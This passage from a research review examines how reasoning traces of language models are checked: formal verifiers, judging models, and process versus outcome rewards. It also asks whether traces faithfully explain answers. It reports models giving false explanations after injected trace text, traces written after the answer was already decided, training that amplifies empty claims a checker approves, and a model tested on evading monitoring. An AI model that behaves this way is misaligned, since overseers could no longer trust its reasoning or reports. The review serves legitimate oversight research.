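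Checking with code seems to help, though the evidence is thin. *VeryTrace* also returns the errors it finds so that the model can repair its trace. With these repairs, a Qwen3 model solved 27 of 30 AIME problems, but it solved 25 when a judging model replaced the code checks. The same change lowered the success rate on the largest planning tasks from 82 to 77 per cent. Keeping the two translation stages separate helped with planning (94.7 per cent, against 88.4 for a single stage) and made little difference on the family puzzles. The separation is incomplete, because the second prompt includes an instruction to add any further assumptions found in the trace to the context. The checker can therefore still take a convenient false assumption as given.

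*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) focuses on whether each step follows from what came before. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. The solver Z3 then tests the step against the statements accepted so far. The step passes if those statements entail it and fails if they contradict it. If they do neither, the language model looks for missing premises in the source document or in common sense, and Z3 tests the step again with those premises added.

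In their worked example, a trace concludes that Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step states that Charlie is at most 18 that year. This doesn't follow from the birth year alone, so the language model supplies a premise about any person *x* in any year *y*:

age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birthYear(*x*)

The step now follows, since 2023 − 2005 = 18. The source document contains the rule that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies, and Z3 derives the conclusion from that rule.

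The example also shows how easily a formula can fail to capture its intended meaning. Feng and colleagues state that the premise would contradict the step if it had put Charlie's age at no more than 15. But the two would be consistent, because an age of 10 satisfies both limits. Z3 would classify the step as unsupported rather than contradictory. A human reader knows that someone born in 2005 is 17 or 18 in 2023, but the formula sets only an upper limit.

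The table shows how many traces passed on three datasets and how often the final answers were right. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Traces that passed | Right answers among passed traces | Right answers among rejected traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial rule puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% |
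| LegalBench-SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% |

On the rule puzzles, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. On the biomedical questions, a pass makes a right answer only about four percentage points more likely, and three-quarters of the traces fail. Some traces with right answers may well have deserved rejection, so these figures don't measure how well the system judges reasoning. They do show that, outside artificial puzzles, most traces fail and failure is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and current models would probably translate more steps successfully.

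Most of the coverage comes from the added premises. When Feng and colleagues ran the check without them, the pass rates fell to 3.3, 2.9 and 0.6 per cent. But an added premise can make a bad step pass as easily as a sound one. The harbour step about lists would pass if the language model added the premise that text without lists has no commas. Z3 can reject a premise that contradicts earlier statements, but it cannot detect that this one is false. Feng and colleagues therefore use a judging model to assess the premises, and it rated 84 to 93 per cent of the commonsense ones acceptable.

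### Proof assistants

Lean, a proof assistant widely used in mathematics, checks formal steps about as reliably as any checker can. The models in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) write their proofs directly in Lean, so Lean can mark each command as valid or invalid without any translation. But those models don't produce the long natural-language reasoning that people hope to read.

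In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a small, seven-billion-parameter model to write prose and Lean together. Even after training, only 13.8 per cent of its responses to hard logic puzzles had both a right answer and a proof that passed. Many of the passing proofs were a single automated command with little connection to the prose.

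In their own method, PRoSFI, the model writes prose and also fills in a record for each step, with an identifier, the premises or earlier steps that the step depends on (fewer than five), the logical rule, and the conclusion in formal notation. A prover takes the listed dependencies as given and tries to derive the conclusion from them, so the model never has to write a proof. The last conclusion must match the statement that the puzzle is about. The puzzles come from a dataset that already includes formal versions of the premises, which removes much of the translation problem.

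The prover checks only the records. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formal conclusions may not cover everything in the reasoning, so a trace can pass every formal check and still be unsound. They estimated how often the reasoning as a whole was sound by using another language model as a judge. The judge's verdicts agreed much more closely with the results of the formal checks than with whether the final answer was right.

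Error messages from Lean can also help a model to repair a failed attempt, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *VeriLogic*. Over several rounds of repair, the share of formalisations that passed rose from 58.0 to 99.6 per cent, and the share of proofs that passed rose from 42.3 to 76.4 per cent. The first figure measures only whether Lean accepts the formal statements as well formed, not whether they mean the same as the original sentences. The system works separately towards the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", but Lean checks only the first two, because a proof can establish that a statement or its negation follows from the premises, while failing to find either proof doesn't establish that neither exists.

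### When the translation is wrong

All the methods that translate prose can approve a formal statement that differs from the sentence in the trace. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 12,784 steps from mathematics solutions that human experts had marked as error-free and had a language model alter each step to make it false. Eight systems then translated both versions into Lean, and an automated prover tried to prove each translation or its negation. If the prover proved the translation of a false step, the translator had silently corrected the error.

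In one case, a step started from 3ˣ = 5 and arrived at 51 instead of the correct 45. The translator Kimina declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable. When Kimina translated the original step, with 45, it correctly declared *x* to be a real number. A similar failure on the harbour trace would be translating "the answer has no commas" as "the number of commas is at least zero", which is true of every text.

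All four translators built specifically for Lean had high rates of silent correction. Goedel was the best of them at keeping valid steps valid, and on the three harder datasets it was also the most likely to turn a false step into a provable one. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean proofs. The four general-purpose models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected fewer steps.

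Goedel still had the best combined score of the specialised translators, because the score also counts translations that fail outright and valid steps that become false. That ranking is misleading for checking reasoning, because a silent correction, unlike a failed translation, looks exactly like a pass. The test also underestimates the problem, since a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score even though its output had nothing to do with the trace.

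Lean can also reject sound mathematics. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof in both prose and Lean, then labelled the prose according to whether Lean accepted the formal step. Claude Opus 5 audited a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of the failed steps in those 20 proofs had problems such as a rewrite in the wrong direction or an automated command that couldn't finish. The team removed proofs whose first failure was of this kind. In this study, a pass was much stronger evidence than a failure, probably because the same model wrote both versions of each step and a second model confirmed that they matched.

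### Judging models

A judging model can assess prose directly, which avoids errors in translating it into a formal language. It can also assess steps that have no formal version. However, its verdicts are not guaranteed to be correct.

Current judges of mathematical proofs are good but far from dependable. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four commercial models to label every step in 200 proofs, half of which contained an error. Claude Opus 5 labelled every step correctly in 80.3 per cent of the proofs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 78.3, GPT-5.6 Sol in 75.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 71.7. On PRMBench, a separate test that involves finding the first wrong step, all four scored between 47 and 49 per cent. Training on the Lean-based labels raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on the 200 proofs from 48.2 to 74.7 per cent, so specialised judges can be small.

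When a second judge agrees with the first, it adds much less assurance than their individual accuracies suggest. All four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. If their errors had been independent, at the rates above, all four would have mislabelled fewer than one. Some of the 26 may be mistakes in the benchmark, since even the steps that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues class as mathematical errors sometimes look sound to an auditor, but the conclusion holds either way.

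### How small errors add up

A checker that tests each step is more likely to wrongly reject a valid trace when the trace is long. Suppose it passes each valid step with probability 0.95, and its errors on different steps are independent. A valid trace of *n* steps then passes every check with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 77 per cent for 5 steps, 60 per cent for 10 and 36 per cent for 20. To pass nine in ten valid traces of 20 steps, the checker would need to pass about 99.5 per cent of valid steps.

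Suppose the same checker wrongly approves 10 per cent of invalid steps. A 20-step trace with one bad step then passes with probability 0.95¹⁹ × 0.10, or about 3.8 per cent. If half of all traces are valid and the other half have one bad step, about 90 per cent of the traces that pass are valid. On a harder set of problems, where only one trace in ten is valid, that figure drops to about 51 per cent with the same checker.

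A developer could reject fewer valid traces by scoring each trace on the share of its steps that pass. A valid trace would then score 0.95 on average, but the trace with one bad step would score 0.91, and noise could easily hide a difference that small.

Errors are seldom independent in practice. A translator may fail on one kind of notation wherever it appears, so rejections cluster in the traces that use it. More than 36 per cent of the valid 20-step traces would then pass, but the checker would be consistently wrong about one kind of reasoning.

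A checker's wrong approvals do more damage in training than in evaluation. In an evaluation, the model has already written its traces, so the checker's mistakes only distort the score. People can inspect a sample by hand, estimate the error rate and correct for it. Training changes the traces in response to the checker's verdicts, so whatever the checker wrongly approves becomes more common.

A simplified case shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that in each round of training, a developer keeps the traces that pass the checker and trains the model to imitate them. At first, 99 traces in 100 are valid 20-step traces, which pass 36 per cent of the time. The remaining trace makes an empty claim that the checker always approves. That one trace would raise the pass rate in an evaluation by less than a percentage point, but empty claims make up 2.7 per cent of the traces after one round of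 training and 63 per cent after five.

Wrongly rejecting valid traces makes this worse. If valid traces had passed 95 per cent of the time, the empty claims would have reached only 1.3 per cent after five rounds, because sound reasoning would have earned almost as much reward. GRPO differs in detail but also reinforces whatever passes more often than the rest of its group.

### What resists checking

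A reasoning trace can have faults even when every claim is true and every verdict is right. For example, "Saturday has eight letters" is true of a word in the harbour answer but irrelevant to the request. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to explain code and make a checkable claim about it. The claims were correct, but the explanations, though fluent, described unrelated algorithms. A simple classifier could recover the correct claim from the model's internal activations over the explanation 98.6 per cent of the time, so even that test didn't expose the problem. These models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may rarely fail so badly, but a checker that looks only at the structured claim would miss the same fault in a model of any size.

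Recording dependencies helps a little in finding unnecessary steps. In *VeryTrace* and PRoSFI, each step lists the steps it relies on, so a program can trace the links back from the conclusion and find steps that nothing uses. But the program can't easily detect a listed step that wasn't needed.

Omissions are harder still to check, because there is no text to examine. When the request states all its constraints, a program can at least confirm that the trace covers each one, but checks will miss a consideration that nobody listed. In Lean, a proof that leaves out a case fails because the theorem remains unproved. Ordinary reasoning doesn't have to be complete in this way, so a trace for the harbour request could contain only true statements and never consider whether a reader would learn anything about the town.

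A judging model or a person still has to assess questions of taste and judgement, such as whether the evening was a good choice of topic. Translating these questions into logic doesn't help, because someone would still have to define a good description.

Traces also contain plans that the model drops midway. Suppose the harbour trace began, "I'll open with the fishing fleet. No, the request is about the town, so I'll start with the hill." A checker that compares every plan with the answer would count the first plan as broken, although dropping it was good reasoning. VeriCoT has no step for withdrawing an accepted formula, so if it accepts a mistake that the model later corrects, Z3 rejects the correction as a contradiction. In *VeryTrace*, a comma in a draft could make the whole trace fail if the translator had made the comma ban an invariant, but the trace could pass if the ban were a goal.

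A checker could skip any step that the model takes back, but it would then have to detect when the model does so, which is another judgement about prose. Any number of false statements could also go unchecked, as long as the model later withdrew them.

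## When only the answer is rewarded, does the reasoning explain the answer?

Even a perfect checker would show only that a trace is valid, not that it is faithful to how the model produced its answer. A trace can be valid, faithful, both or neither, as four responses to the harbour request illustrate.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The trace plans "harbour" for sentences one and three, and the model puts the word there because of the plan. | The model has settled on its sentences before it writes the trace, which is a flawless checklist with every count right. |
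| Invalid | The trace counts "harbour" twice in a draft that has it once, and the model submits the draft because of the miscount. | The trace puts "harbour" in sentence two, but the model ignores this and uses the word in sentences one and three. |

An outcome reward gives full marks to three of these responses. Only the faithful but invalid one fails, because its miscount affects the answer. Training could prevent that failure by making the model count better or by making its answers depend less on its traces, and an outcome reward doesn't favour one fix over the other.

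The computation a model does while reading a request can be enough to determine a short answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, before the model starts to reason. It is unlikely to determine the exact wording of a whole paragraph. Most experiments on whether reasoning explains the answer use tasks with short answers.

### Measuring whether the answer depends on the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, followed two properties of traces through outcome-only training. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer changes when someone cuts the trace short. For a trace of *n* tokens, the researchers keep the first *k*, make the model answer at once, and record the probability *p*ₖ of the answer it gave in the full run. They compare this with *p*ₙ, the probability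 after the whole trace, and average over all the cuts:

CIR = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₙ), summed over *k* from 1 to *n*

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In bits, it is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose the eventual answer has probability 0.1 throughout the first half of the trace and 0.9 from then on. The divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.53, so the CIR is about 0.27. If the probability had been 0.9 from the first token, the CIR would be 0.

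A low CIR can also mean that the decisive step came early in the trace. If that step came a tenth of the way through in the same example and the rest was double-checking, the CIR would be only 0.05, even though the answer depended on the trace.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader can recover an answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace *t*, which leaves *t*′. They then ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question *q* and once without it:

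SR = 1 if answer(*q*, *t*′) = answer(*t*′), and 0 otherwise

If the trace contains everything needed, adding the question should not change the reader's answer. Yu and colleagues call SR a permissive measure because a trace can pass with some steps missing. SR is also permissive because it compares the reader's two answers with each other, so a trace that leads the reader to the same wrong answer twice scores 1.

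SR suits questions with one short answer. It would make little sense for the harbour request, because no reader could reconstruct the exact wording of the three sentences from even an excellent plan.

### What outcome training did to both measures

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that programs can score. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. The final CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

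On some of these tasks, the traces no longer contained any real reasoning. Asked to fill in a small sudoku grid, the trained model restated the rules, wrote that it would use them to deduce the missing numbers, and then gave its answer. Wang and colleagues described the same lazy reasoning in instruction following. A Llama model trained on another grid puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its trace, copied from the template in its prompt.

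Tasks with higher CIR and SR before training tended to have higher values afterwards (rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low values on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model's SR generally improved, but its CIR stayed near zero on some tasks.

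When a model improves at a task while its reasoning decays, it most likely didn't need the reasoning. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained more models on the same tasks and rewards, but with a prompt that made them answer directly. Qin and colleagues' work on instruction following lacked this control. On tasks where the reasoning model had finished with both CIR and SR below 0.15, the direct models were about five points more accurate on average. On tasks where either measure was high, the reasoning models did better by 18 points.

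So an outcome reward seems to preserve reasoning that the model needs and let the rest deteriorate. This fits the results on competition mathematics, where the same training raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56 on the hardest level of the MATH dataset. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) gives a more pessimistic review of earlier work, citing several studies in which training for reasoning weakened the link between trace and answer, including one where models followed a corrupted step less often after training.

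### Restoring the link with examples or rewards

Fine-tuning on a few good examples before reinforcement learning made a large difference. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They removed the final answers and fine-tuned the small model on what remained, so that it would learn how to approach the task rather than memorize answers. They then applied the usual outcome reward. The values below are approximate readings from the end of training.

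| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 0.3 without the examples and reached 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets. The rise in SR was partly by design, since o3-mini was prompted to write reasoning that a verifier could follow to the same answer. The rise in CIR is more informative because supervised fine-tuning doesn't require the model to rely on the traces it imitates. Even so, once the model could write useful steps, its answers came to depend on them.

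The researchers also tried doing without examples, by adding one of the measures to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + *α* × SR, or reward = outcome reward + *β* × CIR

A weight of 1 worked best for each measure. Adding either measure to the reward raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. To save computation, the CIR reward cut each trace at ten points instead of at every token. Accuracy also stayed about the same in three further runs with the CIR reward. Calling the reader model cost too much to repeat the runs with the SR reward.

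A model could easily earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, because the reader would then not need to see the question separately. Yu and colleagues therefore defined a stricter measure, SR−, which is computed after removing paraphrases of the question from the trace. The models trained with the extra rewards also improved on SR−, so copying can't account for the whole gain. But SR− was used only for evaluation. A longer training run could still drift towards copying, since the reward favours it. CIR has a similar weakness, because a model can raise it by delaying the decisive step until the end of the trace.

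Neither reward makes the reasoning correct. In one puzzle, the model had to find the minimum number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the SR reward, it counted ten swaps for each of the two possible patterns, then gave the minimum as −1. After training with the CIR reward, it filled two long lists with three-digit numbers that had no visible connection to the string, then answered 557. Both traces contain the concrete intermediate steps that the rewards encourage, but both would fail a check of whether each step follows from the previous one.

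The clearest illustration comes from the MATH run, where accuracy and both measures rose. Yu and colleagues present a trace from the trained model as an example of its clearer and more detailed reasoning. The question asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|, which is a square standing on one corner, with an area of 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and gets 4.5 by taking half of its base of 6 times its height of 1.5. Because the final answer is correct, an outcome reward would reinforce every step, including the wrong ones.

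### How often a right answer comes with an invalid trace

Such coincidences are hard to count in ordinary mathematics, because someone has to read every solution. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial word problems called iGSM, for which a program can check each step exactly. A typical problem is to find how many organs there are in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees in the marsh and the number of each organ in a manatee. The generator that writes the problem also records which quantities depend on which. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every value is a whole number from 0 to 22.

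Each sentence of a trace defines one quantity from earlier ones. A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

- it uses only names that it has already defined
- each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes
- the arithmetic is right
- the last step defines the quantity in the question

The researchers trained small transformers with 124 million parameters from scratch to imitate traces. Every trace in the main training set was valid and had no unnecessary steps. Training problems needed up to 15 operations, and test problems up to 23, with 4,096 problems at each level.

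| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share of those invalid traces that only a comparison with the problem exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51% |

The last column matters most to anyone who reads traces. It covers traces that are grammatical and have correct sums but use the wrong quantities. In the salt-marsh problem, the marsh happens to have 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so a step that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands still gets the right total. At 23 operations, about 16 per cent of all right answers came with a misleading trace of this kind. Most of the other invalid traces didn't parse, which a reader would notice.

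The exact percentages depend partly on the arithmetic, which has only 23 possible values, so two quantities are often equal by chance. At the hardest level, 377 traces used the wrong inputs. Chance equality explains 234 of them, and in another 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Both coincidences would be rarer with ordinary numbers. The trend is more robust, as doubling the length of training barely changed it, and in three separate training runs between 68 and 71 per cent of right answers at the hardest level had valid traces.

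Valid traces still led to the right answer more often than invalid ones. At 23 operations, 94 per cent of valid traces did so, compared with 32 per cent of invalid ones. The few valid traces with wrong answers passed because the checks don't test whether a step should add or multiply.

Puduppully and colleagues then trained some models on traces taken from other problems. These models correctly answered 82 per cent of problems within the training range, though none of their traces was about the problem being solved. A model trained without traces scored 88 per cent, so the mismatched traces did not improve accuracy. On longer problems, with 15 operations, accuracy fell to 20 per cent for the models with mismatched traces and 25 per cent for the model without traces.

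Scrambling gave a different result. When the researchers shuffled the words in the first tenth of the sentences in each trace, the model learned to begin its own traces with similar gibberish. None of its traces passed the checks, but it scored 98.5 per cent at 15 operations, and at every level it was about as accurate as the model trained on clean traces. With 30 per cent of the sentences shuffled, it still scored 75 per cent at 15 operations. The remaining sentences were intact and the scrambled block still contained the right numbers, so the traces kept much of their useful content. Even so, a model's answer can depend on text that no reader could follow. Such a trace would probably have a high CIR and be of little use to an observer.

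A trace without unnecessary steps can mislead readers about whether the model planned ahead. Earlier researchers took the absence of such steps in iGSM traces as a sign of planning, but the standard problems always ask about the last quantity in the chain. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem and asked about an earlier quantity. On 20-operation problems, the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent, and in a version with more irrelevant facts it rose from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent. Nearly all of these steps led towards the quantity the original question asked about. A model trained on traces with unnecessary steps readily produced them, so their absence in the other traces came largely from the training examples.

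These models never received an outcome reward, and nobody measured whether their traces were faithful. The study is still relevant to outcome rewards because its conditions were so favourable to valid reasoning. Every training trace was valid and nothing rewarded an invalid one, yet nearly a third of the correct answers on the hardest problems came with an invalid trace. An outcome reward would have scored those 750 responses the same as those with valid traces.

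### Putting words into the trace

The most direct way to find out whether a trace affects the answer is to change the trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 requests for lists that each have an item the models almost always include, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the trace, written as if by the model, saying it would leave that item out. The sentence gave either a "plausible" reason, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups, or an "extreme" one, hatred of humans.

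Without the insertion, all three models named the expected item more than 99 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked why the item was missing and used a model to judge whether the explanation acknowledged the inserted reason.

| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that still had the item | Explanations that acknowledged the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
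| DeepSeek-R1 | plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The insertions cut how often the item appeared by 56 to 93 percentage points, so the text in a trace can steer an answer. But the models' own reasoning may not affect answers as strongly. An inserted sentence that reads "NO Einstein" works much like an instruction, which models are extensively trained to follow. A model's own reasoning is rarely so blunt, and it usually agrees with what the model was going to do anyway.

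In their explanations, models typically said that they had favoured scientists whose main work fell within the century, or had wanted a spread of fields. But when the researchers put the same sort of hateful instruction in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 told the user that it had left the item out because the user had asked it to.

The acknowledgement rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low, because Hao and colleagues count 30,000 follow-up questions, which is every run with an insertion, apparently including those where the model still named the item. The rates for plausible reasons could also be too high, because a model might think of Coca-Cola's sugar content on its own. The gap on extreme reasons is far too wide for either problem to explain. The researchers also report that activations in Qwen3-8B during the false explanations resembled those for sycophancy, but the correlation they give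 (0.56) is the highest across the 50 topics, so it overstates the typical link.

The later explanation failed here, but anyone reading the trace would have seen the inserted reason. If the results carry over to reasons that models produce themselves, they support reading traces rather than asking models to explain their answers.

### Do larger models decide before they reason?

The strongest evidence from large models suggests that whether the reasoning explains the answer depends on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). At successive points in each trace, they tried to determine the model's final answer in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the answer from the model's internal activations. They also cut off the trace and made the model answer,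 much as in CIR. Finally, they gave another model the text so far and asked whether that text pointed to an answer yet.

On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the model reading the text could name the answer only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers summarised the mismatch as the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, this was 0.417 on the easier set and 0.012 on the harder one, and for GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227. On the easier questions, much of the trace read as deliberation even though the model already had its answer.

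Backtracking and sudden realisations did signal real uncertainty, since they appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large change in the model's leaning. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, larger models generally had the answer available earlier on the same questions, which is the opposite of what a reader of traces would want.

A probe that appears to detect a decision may be detecting only the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes on the activations just before a model named a wrong candidate in its reasoning. For Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 97 per cent of the time, but a probe for the final answer did hardly better than chance. The result on easy questions still stands. When Han and colleagues ran a similar test on MMLU questions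 with Qwen3-8B's thinking mode on, the final answer was much easier to decode from the activations than the next candidate. Boppana and colleagues also got the same pattern without a probe, by forcing answers.

There is some evidence that early decisions shape the trace that follows. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. They reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test, by pushing the activations in the opposite direction. The trace then often contained a justification for the new decision. This resembles the flawless checklist in the table of four cases, except that here the researchers know what caused the decision because they changed the activations themselves.

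### How far this carries to frontier models

We shouldn't expect the figures from Yu and colleagues and from Puduppully and colleagues to hold for frontier models. The models they tested were tiny by current standards, and a model could often learn to solve the puzzles without writing anything down. Frontier developers train on much harder problems, and the MATH result suggests that reasoning becomes more useful and easier to follow on such problems.

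The condition behind those figures probably does carry over. There is little reason to expect a trace to explain the answer when the model can reach the answer without it, and frontier models can do that on more and more tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests of 14 models on 43 benchmarks with written reasoning blocked. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to the abstract, GPT-5.5's horizon is over three minutes, and horizons are doubling roughly every year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* later put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test suite, but even its low end is above the original study's median forecast of 7 minutes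 by 2028.

A frontier model can easily write three sentences about a harbour without reasoning in text. The same is true of most requests with a handful of verifiable constraints, so the model's trace for such a request could easily have little to do with how it reached the answer. For a software repair that would take an engineer two days, the model still has to do much of the work in text. Even then, it may be able to do each individual step silently, including deciding to cut a corner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its trace, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade monitoring.

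None of the checkers described so far can determine which case a given trace belongs to. A program can check the claim that "harbour" appears in sentences one and three by comparing it with the answer. But whether the model used the claim depends on what it would have written if the claim had been different, which a single trace and answer don't show. To find out, someone has to intervene, for instance by changing the plan to three uses of "harbour" and letting the model continue.

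Suppose a request asks for two items, and the plan in the model's trace is edited to say three. If the answer then has three, the plan can steer the answer. If it still has two, the result is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the trace, or it may have detected that the edited plan conflicts with the request. This makes faithfulness hard to test on constraint-following tasks. The model can always get every rule from the request, so deleting a line from the trace may not change the answer, even if the line is true, relevant and used by the model.

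## What does rewarding checked steps add to rewarding correct answers?

Rewarding checked steps usually makes a reasoning trace more accurate on whatever the checker tests. It improves answers less often, and mainly when the checks provide information about the answer that the outcome reward doesn't.

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared models trained on grade-school mathematics problems with feedback on either the final answer or each step. Both kinds of feedback led to about the same accuracy, and feedback on answers needed far fewer labels, but the reasoning differed. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) summarises the study as finding "flaky" reasoning with outcome feedback and far fewer errors in the reasoning trace with step feedback. OpenTrain AI's *Process Reward Models vs Outcome Reward Models for Reasoning Systems* reports that the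 share of correct-answer solutions with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) is the best-known case for process supervision. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems, and a process reward model learned to predict the labels. When this model chose among many sampled solutions, the system solved 78 per cent of a subset of the MATH dataset. Choosing among finished solutions is a less demanding test of a reward model than training a language model on its scores.

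DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 and gave them up. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to decide whether a step was right, since automatic labels were poor and human labels didn't scale. Reward hacking was also a problem, and retraining the reward model to counter it complicated training.

Newer methods avoid some of these problems. A fixed format defines what counts as a step, and a program can compare each step with a chess engine, a human annotation or a proof assistant rather than relying on a learned model's judgment. As recently as January 2026, Pronesti, Belz and Hou wrote in *Beyond Outcome Verification* that nobody had made process rewards verifiable by deterministic checks.

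### How a trace score changes the advantages

Suppose a model answers the harbour request four more times. Each trace makes four claims about the coming answer: how many sentences it has, where "harbour" first appears, where it appears again, and that there are no commas. The outcome reward is 1 or 0, as before. The trace score is the share of the four claims that turn out to be true, and

total reward = outcome reward + *w* × trace score

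where *w* is the trace weight. The table uses a weight of 0.5.

| Response | Outcome reward | Trace score | Total | Advantage from outcome alone | Advantage from total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful pass: every claim is true | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +1 | +1.30 |
| Lucky pass: the answer ignores a plan for four sentences | 1 | 0.25 | 1.125 | +1 | +0.62 |
| Near miss: the answer follows the plan but has a comma | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | −1 | −0.73 |
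| Muddle: the answer fails and three claims are false | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −1 | −1.18 |

The totals have a mean of 0.781 and a standard deviation of 0.555, so the careful pass gets an advantage of (1.5 − 0.781) ÷ 0.555, or +1.30. GRPO now reinforces the careful pass about twice as strongly as the lucky one, although both earn the same outcome reward. It still discourages the true claims in the near miss as much as the false one.

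A larger weight can make a well-argued wrong answer score higher than a badly argued right one. The near miss and the lucky pass have equal totals when 0.75*w* = 1 + 0.25*w*, which gives a weight of 2, and above that the near miss scores higher. GRPO starts to discourage the lucky pass, despite its correct answer, at weights above 1.6, because its total falls below the group's average. With trace scores between 0 and 1 and a pass-or-fail outcome reward, a weight of 1 or less ensures that no wrong answer outscores a right one.

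The size of the trace reward's weight has no effect when every answer in the group earns the same outcome reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. If all four responses had failed with their trace scores unchanged, their advantages would be +1.35, −0.96, +0.58 and −0.96 at any positive weight. A trace reward can therefore help train a model on requests that it always fails or always passes, where an outcome reward alone provides no training signal. However, a tiny weight gives no protection against a bad checker on those requests.

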